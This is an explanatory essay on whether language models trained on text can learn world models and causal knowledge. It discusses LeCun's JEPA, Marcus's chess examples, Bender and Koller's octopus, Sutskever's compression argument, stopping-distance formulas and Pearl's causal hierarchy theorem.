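The order of learning might matter too. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that children handle fragile things before they learn the word "fragile". Engineers who build robot models often do the reverse, starting with a language model and adding vision and action. Any hands-on training usually comes late and is short. But the paper also acknowledges that nobody knows whether mostly passive training will run into a fundamental limit, and that passive and active learners might arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space. If they do, a learner can learn about causes without choosing its own data, although choosing it helps.

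### What text contains

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects first to the training data. He points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while AI systems that pass the bar exam cannot. LeCun's explanation is that the teenager already has a model of the physical world. A learner already knows that a heavy object keeps moving and that a car still exists after it passes behind a lorry, and only has to connect the pedals and the steering wheel to this knowledge.

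In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, titled *World Models* like the survey mentioned earlier, LeCun compared the amount of data in a language model's training text with the amount a child receives through sight. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 90 trillion bytes. Reading that much would take a person 400,000 years at nine hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. With two million optic nerve fibres each carrying roughly one byte a second, the child has received about 110 trillion bytes through the eyes alone.

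The comparison is less decisive than it sounds. The totals are so close that a three-year-old would have received slightly less data than the language model. Bytes are also a poor measure of knowledge. Most of what the eye receives hardly changes from one moment to the next, while a manual's page on stopping distances summarizes many measurements. Children born blind miss nearly all of this visual data but still learn, by handling things, that a dropped cup falls. This fits Friston's emphasis on action better than LeCun's emphasis on quantity.

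The 20 hours are better evidence, but they support only the claim that learners need a model of the physical world before their first lesson. They don't show that text could not supply part of that model. Current models also train on images and video, so an argument about text alone no longer covers them.

LeCun's answer to this concerns how such models train. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that predicting the next item works for language because the vocabulary is finite, so a network can give every possible next word a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. A frame from a car's camera contains thousands of details, such as the flutter of each leaf, that earlier frames don't determine. A network that has to predict them all uses much of its capacity on such details and tends to produce a blurry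 image.

LeCun even claims that this sort of prediction doesn't work for video at all. That is too strong, since the traffic generators described earlier produce plausible roads. Their more serious fault has little to do with leaves. They often show the same road no matter what the car does.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun proposes to predict a summary of the scene instead of the scene itself. The design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns an observation x into a list of numbers s that represents the state of the world. A second network, the predictor, takes the state and an action a, and predicts the next state:

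s(t) = Enc(x(t))

ŝ(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t))

Training compares the predicted state ŝ(t+1) with the state the encoder computes from the next real observation, and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference. Because the encoder is also being trained, it can learn to leave out details that are impossible to predict. For example, it might encode the cyclist's position and speed but not the leaves.

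This freedom creates a problem that LeCun calls collapse. If the encoder gave the same numbers for every scene, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Designers therefore also train the representation to carry as much information about the input as possible. One recent method does this by encouraging the representations of different inputs to spread evenly in all directions.

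To act, the system searches. It imagines a series of actions, runs the predictor forward one step at a time and scores the result. In outline, it looks for the actions that minimise

task cost(final predicted state) + Σ guardrail cost(each predicted state)

For a car turning right, the task cost might be the distance from the intended road, and the guardrail cost might rise steeply as the car nears a cyclist. LeCun contrasts this with agents built on language models, which he says go straight from a situation to an action without predicting what the action would do. He also wants prediction at several levels, with the higher levels covering longer periods in less detail. His example is a trip from New York to Paris, where one level of the plan is to reach the airport and a lower level is to go down to the street and find a taxi.

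Such a predictor is a world model in the strict sense. LeCun also calls it a causal model, because it predicts the outcome of an intervention. Whether it does so correctly depends on how the actions in its training data were chosen. If drivers braked for hazards that the camera missed, the predictor will learn that braking tends to precede collisions, and a planner that relies on it may avoid braking. The predictor estimates P(next state | state, action), which equals P(next state | state, do(action)) only if the state includes the factors that influenced both the driver's choice and the outcome, or if someone chose the actions without regard to those factors.

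LeCun is less opposed to passive learning than Friston. V-JEPA 2, one of his group's systems, trained on a million hours of video before the researchers added actions so that it could plan for a robot. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) does argue that learners who only observe struggle to tell correlation from causation. But it adds that learning by acting takes an enormous number of attempts and needs a well-specified reward, and it proposes combining the two. LeCun also told Manyika that astronomers, who can't experiment on planets, have found models that are "kind of causal". They did so by choosing a better representation, in which the Earth and the other planets all go round the Sun. If astronomers can do this, observation alone doesn't rule out causal knowledge, but it remains unclear whether training on text leads to a good enough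 representation.

LeCun also has a financial stake in the answer. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to start AMI, a company that builds world models and has raised a reported $1 billion.

### Correlations and maps

Unlike Friston and LeCun, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus requires that people be able to find and query a world model. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defines a world model as a lasting, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things. A chess program has one because it records which piece is on which square and updates that record after every move. Marcus argues that a language model has only correlations among pieces of text about chess, with no representation of the board that anyone can locate.

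Marcus's evidence is that models broke chess rules they could state. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. In 2025 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, to attempt illegal moves after only four and six moves. Marcus says models usually did better in the opening because well-known openings appear in thousands of texts, so imitation is enough. By the middle of a game there are billions of possible positions, and hardly any of them are in the training data. These models are now old, but his explanation would apply to any system that imitates instead of keeping track of the position.

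Marcus had made a related point in 2023, after researchers recovered the approximate positions of cities from the inner workings of a language model. He replied that correlating cities with what people say about them is "no substitute for a map". Chicago and Milwaukee both appear in sentences about the Great Lakes, so a method that tracks word use will place them near each other. The recovered map also put some North American cities in the Atlantic. His collaborator Ernest Davis suggested asking the model how far one of the misplaced cities is from a correctly placed one. If the answer doesn't reflect the misplaced position, the model isn't using the map.

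Davis's test is good because it separates information present in a network from information the network uses. It also suggests the best reply to Marcus, which is that the absence of a visible data structure doesn't show that there is no structure, since nobody can point to the chessboard in a grandmaster's brain either. A model that makes illegal moves may still be tracking the board, but unreliably. Engineers can also supply an explicit structure from outside by letting a language model consult a database or a chess program. Marcus regards web search as only a partial remedy, but he approves of Stockfish, a leading chess program that combines a neural network for judging positions with ordinary code for finding the legal moves.

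A system can keep an explicit record of the world without having a causal model. A database of addresses meets Marcus's definition, but it can't predict how closing a bridge would affect traffic. LeCun's predictor might forecast those effects correctly using numbers that no person can interpret. It would then model causes but fail Marcus's requirement that people be able to inspect the model. Marcus doubts that a function from state and action to next state will be enough for human-level AI, though he allows that a broad enough notion of "state" could include any kind of model. His requirement matters most for trust. An engineer who can read a car's record of nearby vehicles can see that a cyclist is missing from it before the car turns.

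### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that no amount of text can teach a language model meaning, because the model trains only on form. They define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as what connects them to things outside the language.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus finds the cable and listens in. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and over time it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Its replies resemble what B would have sent, so for a while A notices nothing. Then A asks how to build a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to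 fail because it has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the word to one.

The story supports two conclusions that are easy to confuse, that the octopus doesn't know what its messages mean and that its ignorance will eventually show. Coelho Mollo and Millière keep only the first in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). In their version, A may never notice the switch, but the messages still mean nothing to the octopus. The second conclusion matters more to a passenger in a driverless car. A system that always answered and acted correctly when causes changed would have causal grasp, whether or not the word "brake" meant anything to it.

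The question about the catapult is causal, since A wants to know what would happen if someone bent this branch and let go. Present-day assistants can answer it, but this doesn't refute Bender and Koller. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) notes that their argument relies on an implicit analogy between the octopus and a large language model. The analogy is loose here, because the octopus has overheard two people chatting, while a language model has read about levers, ropes, coconuts and very likely catapults. A wrong answer from one model wouldn't prove their case either. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticises papers that cite Bender and Koller as if they had found a fault in certain models that better training could fix. Bender and Koller's claim is that language modelling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

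One reply is that the pattern of relations among words may be enough to identify what they refer to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map language models' representations of words onto vision models' representations of pictures, precisely enough to find the right visual concept from text alone. It infers that the octopus could work out what the islanders' words refer to without having experienced those things. The mapping suggests that text preserves much of how things resemble each other. But someone still has to supply the visual representations, and knowing which object is a coconut doesn't tell the octopus how far it will fly.

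In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) offers a more careful reply. He starts from the idea that an internal structure can represent something by sharing its pattern of relations, as a road map does. He accepts that such matches are too common to prove anything by themselves. Distances in a frog's nervous system might happen to match distances between asteroids, but the frog would still know nothing about asteroids. So he also requires that the system's processing depend on the internal relations, and that its success at its task depend on how well those relations match the outside world.

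There is some evidence for the first condition. In a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, a language model that had to name the capital of Poland added a list of numbers to its internal state, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same numbers while the model was processing "China", they could move its answer towards "Beijing". Adding the numbers had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is at most part of the mechanism.

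The latter condition depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland quietly moves its capital to Kraków and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model whose task is to predict text still succeeds by answering "Warsaw", but a model whose task is to answer correctly fails. He thinks a model's training history determines its task. Pre-training rewards the likely next word whether or not it is true. Later training on human ratings rewards helpful and honest answers, so after that training it makes sense to say that a match with the world explains the model's success.

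The windscreen coating that makes wipers unnecessary is a similar case. A model that keeps repeating the old advice still predicts the manuals perfectly. Human raters might not correct it, because they may not have heard of the coating. Ratings only bring the model's advice into line with what raters believe, so the advice would have to be checked against actual windscreens to make it depend on the coating itself.

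Williams also describes an experiment that could show whether a model's internal structure reflects the world or word statistics. People probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so word statistics would point to the wrong capital. Researchers could adjust a model's internal structure towards the real capitals, or towards the words that most often occur together, and see which improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they pushed a model's internal representations of cities away from the true locations and found that it became worse at naming the right country, but they didn't run the comparison with word statistics. Williams therefore concludes only that text-only models might represent the real world. The same method could test whether they represent causal relations as well as places.

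### Data, training and action

Bender and Koller's argument, LeCun's byte count and his point about the 17-year-old are all about text as data. If they are right, no way of training on text alone will be enough for causal understanding. Testing them means finding out whether text contains enough information to settle causal questions, and how much a model gains when it also learns from pictures and video.

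LeCun's case against predicting every detail is about the training objective, so it would apply even to a model trained on video of every road in the world. Marcus's complaint is also mostly about the objective, since he thinks that learning to continue text yields correlations and not a lasting record of things. Friston's claim that language models need not build a causal model is partly about the objective, because it assumes that prediction alone doesn't require one. Researchers can test these claims by looking inside trained models, if they also check whether the models use what the researchers find there.

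The rest of Friston's argument is about the lack of action, as is the worry of Dupoux and colleagues about learners who only observe. To test it, researchers would have to compare learners that choose and act with learners that only watch the same events. Adding cameras to a language model would partly address LeCun's complaint about data but not the lack of action. Letting a text-only model run its own experiments on a computer would partly address the lack of action but not LeCun's complaint.

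## The case that predicting text well requires modelling what it describes

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, thinks a network has to learn about the world in order to predict text well. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world". He said that a network that seems only to learn statistical correlations in text has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text" to compress those correlations really well. A projection is something like a shadow, and anyone who could predict in detail how a shadow will move would have to know a good deal about the object casting it.

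His example is a detective novel. On the last page the detective gathers everyone and says, "The criminal's name is", and the reader has to predict the next word. If there are eight equally likely suspects, guessing gives a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08, while a reader who has solved the case has a loss close to zero. Better prediction here requires a better grasp of the story, but the incentive is weak. If the novel has 100,000 tokens, solving the crime improves the prediction of only one of them and lowers the average loss by about 0.00002. Learning grammar and the characters' habits of speech lowers the loss much more, so a model will probably learn those first.

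Sutskever could also cite an early experiment. Before its first GPT model, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit in the network came to track whether the review was favourable, without being trained to do so. The reviewer's opinion influences the words that follow, so tracking it improves the network's predictions.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, makes a similar argument in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). He accepts that language models just predict the next word, but says that predicting it really accurately requires understanding the sentences. To demonstrate, he gave GPT-4 a riddle in which the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 told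 him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, because painting those would be a waste.

*Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities* (Buntz, 2024) also reports how Hinton thinks this works. Old autocomplete software suggested "chips" after "fish and" because the three words often occurred together. A language model converts each word into a set of features, lets the features of different words interact, and uses the result to predict the features of the next word. Hinton built a tiny network of this kind in 1985, with about 1,000 adjustable weights and 100 training examples. Features let a network predict sentences that were not in its training text. If "caravan" shares enough features with "car", a model trained on text about worn tyres on cars can predict a sentence about worn tyres on caravans.

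Hinton defines understanding as this process. By that definition, a model could understand a manual and still give the wrong answer when the causes change, because the features that help it predict a sentence may reflect how people write about tyres more than how tyres behave. Hinton was still defending the claim in 2025, according to Kalvapalle's report on his lecture, *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (2025). *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

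### Two defences from philosophers

Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, regards the small amount of information in text as the reason language models work, whereas LeCun regards it as a handicap. Thirty seconds of low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, nearly as much as the whole of *War and Peace*, which takes up about 3. Writers record what people care about and leave out the rest, which in LeCun's terms is the encoder's work. This makes predicting the next word manageable, while predicting the next video frame is not. Rothschild observes that the only AI systems to reason well across many subjects are those with extensive training on language. However, writers had human readers in mind and did not need to explain what those readers already knew, such as how a pedal feels underfoot.

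*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026), from the University of Bucharest, addresses the argument from action that Friston and others make. It grants that language models cannot build a world model for themselves, because that takes interaction with the world. But someone who has already built one can talk sensibly about the world without acting on it. People also pass on parts of their models in words, as when an instructor warns a learner in July about ice. A language model could therefore acquire part of a model that people built by acting. This is a good reply to Friston because it explains how a passive learner might benefit from experiments it never performed.

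The paper's other main argument, that similar behaviour in similar environments points to similar internal models, is weaker. The paper cites a study in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies with 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for human experts. A gap of 18 percentage points is little evidence that the models and the experts worked in the same way. Even behaviour that matches closely can have different causes. The network that brakes whenever the dashboard light is on behaves almost exactly like the human driver in the recordings, but it follows a different rule.

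### Prediction as compression

Sutskever's argument relies on a mathematical link between prediction and compression. Suppose two people have copies of the same language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. The sender can use short codes for words the model gives a high probability and longer codes for the rest. With an ideal code, a word with probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a probability of 1/8 takes three. This is the training loss, measured in bits. Lowering the loss and shortening the message are therefore the same task, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains. Researchers have used language models in this way to compress text, images and audio without losing any data.

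*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) describes how far the loss can fall. The average loss is the sum of two quantities:

L = H + D

H is the uncertainty that remains about the next token even for someone who knows the true probabilities. D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Training can reduce D but has no effect on H.

The argument for a world model is that the loss falls only if the network captures regularities in the text. The shortest description of those regularities is often the process that generates them, so training favours a network that represents that process.

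The claim about regularities is largely right. A network can also lower its loss on the training text by memorising it, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that language models memorise some passages word for word. But they cannot memorise everything. Hinton put the biggest chatbots of 2023 at about a trillion connections, and LeCun's estimate of the training text is 30 trillion tokens. The regularities can extend well beyond the next word. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising the next-token loss is enough to make a model's writing harder for a test to distinguish from the kind of text it trained on, even if nobody trains the model against such a test. A test could easily
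detect a model that gave one stopping distance at the top of a page and contradicted it at the bottom.

The claim about the shortest account holds for the planets, whose positions fill volumes of tables but follow from a law of gravity that fits on one line. It is less helpful with the wipers. The causal model needs six numbers: the chance of rain, the chance of wipers in rain and in dry weather, and three crash risks. A model in which wipers cause rain also needs six: the chance of wipers, the chance of rain with wipers on and with them off, and the same three crash risks. Both models predict records of ordinary trips equally well. Compression therefore gives no reason to prefer the true model to the false one, although the two give different predictions about what happens when somebody switches on the wipers.

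The phrase "the process that produced the text" is also ambiguous. In *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, it is a function from the text so far to the probabilities of the next token. A model with the lowest possible loss matches that function, but nothing in the function refers to roads. Sutskever means people and the things they write about. The two meanings are connected, but the process also includes a manual's editor who copies a table from the last edition. The network trained on Amazon reviews learned to detect the reviewer's opinion, which affects the wording more directly than the product's faults do.

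The conclusion that training favours the generating process needs a further assumption. The loss measures the length of the message but not the size of the network that sender and receiver both need. A large network can therefore keep many separate rules where one would do, with little increase in loss. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* finds that the theory linking prediction and compression does not yet give guarantees for actual large language models.

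Experiments also suggest that ordinary training can miss the compact account. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) write that next-token prediction alone does not guarantee one. They also trained networks to predict their own next internal state from the current state and the next token. This extra task has the form of a world model in the strict sense, with a token in place of the action. These networks did better than ordinary ones on tests of world modelling, reasoning and planning. If next-token training already led reliably to the most compact model, the extra task should have made little difference.

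### Three ways to know a stopping distance

The UK Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road, lists typical stopping distances for six speeds. Each is the sum of a thinking distance, which the car covers before the driver brakes, and a braking distance.

| Speed (mph) | Thinking distance (m) | Braking distance (m) | Printed total (ft) | Total by the rule (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
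| 20 | 6 | 6 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 9 | 14 | 75 | 75 |
| 40 | 12 | 24 | 118 | 120 |
| 50 | 15 | 38 | 175 | 175 |
| 60 | 18 | 55 | 240 | 240 |
| 70 | 21 | 75 | 315 | 315 |

The last column comes from a simple rule. The thinking distance in feet equals the speed in miles per hour, and the braking distance in feet is the speed squared divided by 20. At 40 mph, the rule's total differs from the printed one by two feet, probably because somebody rounded the distance to 36 metres and converted it back to feet.

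Imagine three language models that have read the Code. One has memorised the table, so it has no answer for 45 mph. Another has found the rule and calculates 45 + 45²/20, or about 146 feet. The third represents what happens between the tyres and the road:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed, t is the driver's thinking time, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. The formula assumes the driver brakes as hard as the tyres allow. The Code's table corresponds to a thinking time of about 0.68 seconds and a coefficient of friction of about 0.67. In Mitchell's terms, these models are a look-up table, an orrery and a simulator.

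A correct answer at 45 mph doesn't prove that a model has found the rule, because averaging the printed totals for 40 and 50 mph gives 146.5 feet, almost the same as the rule gives. The difference is clearer at a speed outside the table, such as 100 mph. There the rule gives 600 feet, while a model that keeps adding the table's last step, 75 feet for every 10 mph, gets 540. Millière and Buckner describe the sceptical view that language models mostly interpolate, meaning they succeed on cases similar to their training examples and become unreliable elsewhere. The question about 100 mph can test whether a model does this.

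The rule alone does not give the stopping distance on ice. If friction falls to a tenth of its usual value, the simulator multiplies the braking distance by ten and leaves the thinking distance unchanged, because ice does not slow the driver's reactions. At 30 mph, the stopping distance is then 30 + 450, or 480 feet. For a distracted driver who takes twice as long to react on a dry road, the simulator gives 60 + 45, or 105 feet.

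Memorisation is the best of the three at predicting the Code's table. It gets the 118 right, which the rule and the simulator both miss, and a network with billions of connections can easily store six rows. The rule starts to help when the training text also includes other speeds, for instance in exam questions and accident reports.

The Code warns that stopping distances at least double in wet weather because the tyres have less grip, and that they can be ten times as long on ice. A network that connects distance to grip, as the simulator does, will predict such sentences better, but it can do so without separating thinking distance from braking distance. Ten times the usual 75 feet is 750 feet, which the simulator produces only if friction falls to a sixteenth. "Ten times" may be a sensible warning to drivers, but training on it favours a model that writes "ten times" over one that works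 out 480 feet, the distance if friction falls to a tenth.

Training on every country's manual should help a model learn the physics behind stopping distances. German driving schools teach that the thinking distance in metres is three tenths of the speed in kilometres per hour, and the braking distance is the speed squared divided by 100. At 50 km/h this gives a stopping distance of 40 metres, while the British rule gives about 24. Both rules follow from the same formula, with different values for thinking time and friction. A network that represented those two quantities could reproduce many countries' tables from two numbers per country. The compression argument is strongest here, because the shortest account of all the manuals includes more physics than is needed to describe any one of them.

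The network still has to apply the formula to cases the manuals don't cover. Suppose a new tyre grips ice a third as well as an ordinary tyre grips a dry road. At 30 mph, the simulator gives a stopping distance of 30 + 135 = 165 feet. If no text mentions such a tyre, a model that outputs 750 feet has the same training loss as one that outputs 165. The loss weights each passage by how often it occurs, so a passage that never occurs has no weight, and the best predictor of the manuals could output either figure.

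A defender can reply that few shortcuts work across so many different texts. A model that has also read physics textbooks, tyre reviews and arguments about winter driving would need a great many special rules to predict them all without representing grip. This makes the correct answer more likely, but how much more depends on how the network generalises, which the compression argument doesn't settle. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a 2019 language model that did very well at judging whether one sentence implied another. It had relied on clues such as how many words the sentences shared, and its performance fell sharply when researchers removed those clues.

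In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever suggested that a good enough predictor could work out what an exceptionally wise person would do, even if no such person existed, because it would have learned from ordinary people how thoughts and feelings lead to behaviour. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he still described pre-training data as the world "projected by people onto text", but he also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and later has a less successful career than one who practised for 100. He thinks teenagers learn to drive quickly partly because they have a built-in sense of how well they are doing. He believes machines can learn as people do, but he no longer expects 100 times more of the same training to transform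 them.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics has since provided evidence that language models can go beyond their training text. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

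A look-up table could not have produced this, because nobody had written a proof for it to store. It is also implausible that Claude merely imitated the style of mathematical writing, because a single step that sounded right but didn't follow would have failed the check. Some people infer that a system trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens, and so cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy", and it is very hard to defend after 2026.

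Another result shows that such systems can depart from what most of their training text implies. Computer scientists had long used the 3SUM hypothesis as a standard assumption. It states, roughly, that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes time proportional to the square of the list's length. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted it by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

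These results are less informative about causes in the physical world. In mathematics, the definitions and axioms determine what follows, and a checker can reject a mistake at once. No unrecorded factor affects the answer, as rain missing from an accident record may have affected the accident. A driver depends on facts that no definition settles, such as how much grip the next bend offers, and may not discover a mistake until the car skids.

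It is also unclear how much credit next-word prediction deserves. Claude's training includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, and Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In 2023 Sutskever described the later stages of training as teaching a network how to behave, without adding new knowledge. But in 2025 he told Patel that, from what he had read, companies were using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. A model that can test a proof and try again is also no longer the passive learner that Friston described.

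The results do bear on one part of causal reasoning, which is deducing the effect of an intervention once somebody has written down the wiper model or the stopping-distance formula. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis should easily calculate that the new tyre needs 165 feet to stop. To do so unprompted, it would have to recognise that the formula applies and know the tyre's grip on ice, which someone has to measure.

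## Whether causes can be learned from text alone

A system with the right causal model can deduce what an intervention would do, but learning that model is a separate problem. A theorem establishes a limit on how much of the model a learner can work out from a record of ordinary events alone, however long the record is. A learner that reads driving manuals may be able to learn more, because manuals contain much more than records of events.

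### The causal hierarchy theorem

A structural causal model fixes the answers to all of Pearl's questions, which concern associations, interventions and counterfactuals. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) asked when the answers to one kind of question settle the answers to the next. Associations settle the results of interventions in a model if every model with the same variables and associations also gives the same results for interventions. They call this a collapse, and use the same definition for when the results of interventions settle counterfactuals.

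Their causal hierarchy theorem states that a collapse almost never occurs. Without further assumptions, observational data almost never settle what interventions would do, and experiments almost never settle what would have happened in particular cases. "Almost never" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Each possible model corresponds to a point in a space, models that give the same answers to every question share a point, and the points where a collapse occurs take up no volume.

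Two small models show why associations are not enough. Suppose a roadside camera records whether each passing car has its brake lights on and whether it is slowing down. Each is a fair coin, and the two always agree. In the lights model, a coin decides whether the lights come on, and the lights slow the car:

lights = coin, slowing = lights

In the pedal model, a coin decides whether the driver presses the pedal, which the camera cannot see. The pedal switches on the lights and slows the car:

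pedal = coin, lights = pedal, slowing = pedal

Now suppose a mechanic switches the lights on by hand. To compute the effect, we again delete the equation for the lights and leave the others unchanged. The car is then certain to slow in the lights model, but in the pedal model it slows only if the driver happens to be pressing the pedal, which has a probability of 0.5.

| | Lights model | Pedal model |
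|---|---|---|
| Share of cars with lights on and slowing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of cars with lights off and not slowing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of slowing, given that the camera sees lights on | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of slowing if a mechanic switches the lights on | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of slowing if a mechanic switches the lights off | 0 | 0.5 |

More footage would not help distinguish the two models, because both predict the same footage. A network trained to predict the footage would reach the same loss whichever model it learned, and so would a network that wrongly treated slowing as the cause of the lights.

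The general proof works the same way. When some of the observed variables depend on each other, Bareinboim and colleagues build an alternative model in which a single hidden factor, like the pedal, determines all the observed variables and none of them affects any other. This model fits the observations perfectly but gives different predictions for interventions. They also show how to build such an alternative when the variables are unrelated, so every model has one. The theorem's "almost never" could therefore be replaced with "never" for the step from observation to intervention.

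Less obviously, a lack of association doesn't rule out a causal effect. In one of their examples, half of a group of patients take a treatment and half of the group recover, with the same recovery rate among treated and untreated patients. The treatment may have no effect, but the records would be the same if it could cure all the untreated patients who stayed ill. Those patients make up a quarter of the group, so treating everyone would then raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

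Experiments would settle every counterfactual about the lights model. If switching the lights on always slows the car and switching them off never does, we know how either action would have affected any particular car. In most cases, experiments leave some counterfactuals unsettled. For example, an experiment could not show whether wipers would have prevented 80% or all of the crashes that happened in rain without them.

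### What the theorem leaves open

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. Much of their field studies which assumptions, added to observational data, make a causal question answerable. The wiper calculation, for example, worked because of the assumption that rain was the confounder. Bareinboim (2025) describes the general procedure as an engine that takes a question, data and assumptions about the causal model, and determines whether the data and assumptions are enough to compute an answer.

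One useful and fairly weak assumption is that causes and effects do not look unrelated by coincidence. It would rule out the treatment that works only on people who never take it, but it would not help with the brake lights, where the two variables are as closely related as they can be.

Papers about language models sometimes drop these qualifications. Chang and Geng (2026), for example, write in *RAudit* that associational data "cannot answer interventional questions", which makes it sound as if a hospital could learn nothing about a drug from its records, even with good knowledge of why doctors prescribe it. By contrast, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) keeps the phrase "for almost all" when it cites the theorem.

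*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the argument that good compression leads to causal knowledge. It constructs a family of causal models in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, however many variables there are. The description needed to answer the interventional questions grows with the square of the number of variables. A learner that compresses observations as far as possible would gain nothing by storing this extra information. This is a worst case, and the gap may be smaller in real traffic. The result also assumes a learner that sees only the variables, whereas text can include causal facts that people have already worked out.

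### Observing cars and observing sentences

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl wrote that nobody can answer interventional questions from purely observational information. A language model in pre-training only observes text, but it can still learn about interventions on cars because the text may describe them. The variables in its data are words, whereas the camera's variables are lights and slowing. If manuals contain the sentence "Switching the brake lights on by hand does not slow the car", a network that predicts it well has stored the answer to an interventional question about cars as an association between words.

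The theorem still applies to the words themselves. Suppose two publishers' manuals always give the same advice on braking. One publisher may copy the other, or both may copy the government's code. The text doesn't show whether rewriting one manual would change the other, just as the footage didn't show whether the lights slow the car, though drivers rarely need to know how publishers influence each other.

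They do need to know about brakes, and a manual gives them far more information than the camera could. It contains results of braking trials on deliberately wetted tracks, instructions that link actions to results, and plain claims about what causes what. Suppose it states that the pedal slows the car and that the lights only signal to drivers behind. Anyone who accepts this has the structure of the pedal model, and can combine it with the footage to work out that cars would still slow half the time if the lights were switched on by hand.

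Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, describe a "loop hole" in the theorem. The theorem requires causal assumptions, but those assumptions can be part of the observed data. The paper calls one causal model "meta" relative to another if observing the first is enough to answer interventional questions about the second. For example, a model of what encyclopedias contain can be meta relative to a model of the things they describe.

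One example starts from a real correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head. Wealth is a plausible confounder. In a simplified version, three fair coin flips determine whether a country is rich, has a taste for chocolate and has a talent for science. It eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and has the taste, and wins many prizes if it is rich and has the talent. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do. The data can also include a causal diagram as an observed "variable". In this diagram, wealth affects both chocolate consumption and prizes, and no arrow runs from chocolate to prizes. A reader of the diagram can conclude that making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the share of winners at a quarter.

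The reader has to trust the diagram, because if every author had drawn the same wrong arrow, the text would look the same as if the arrow were right. Testimony therefore gets around the theorem by supplying the assumptions it requires, and the authors or their sources need some basis for those assumptions. Disagreement between sources can expose some errors, but agreement is weak evidence if everyone copied the same book.

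### Causal parrots

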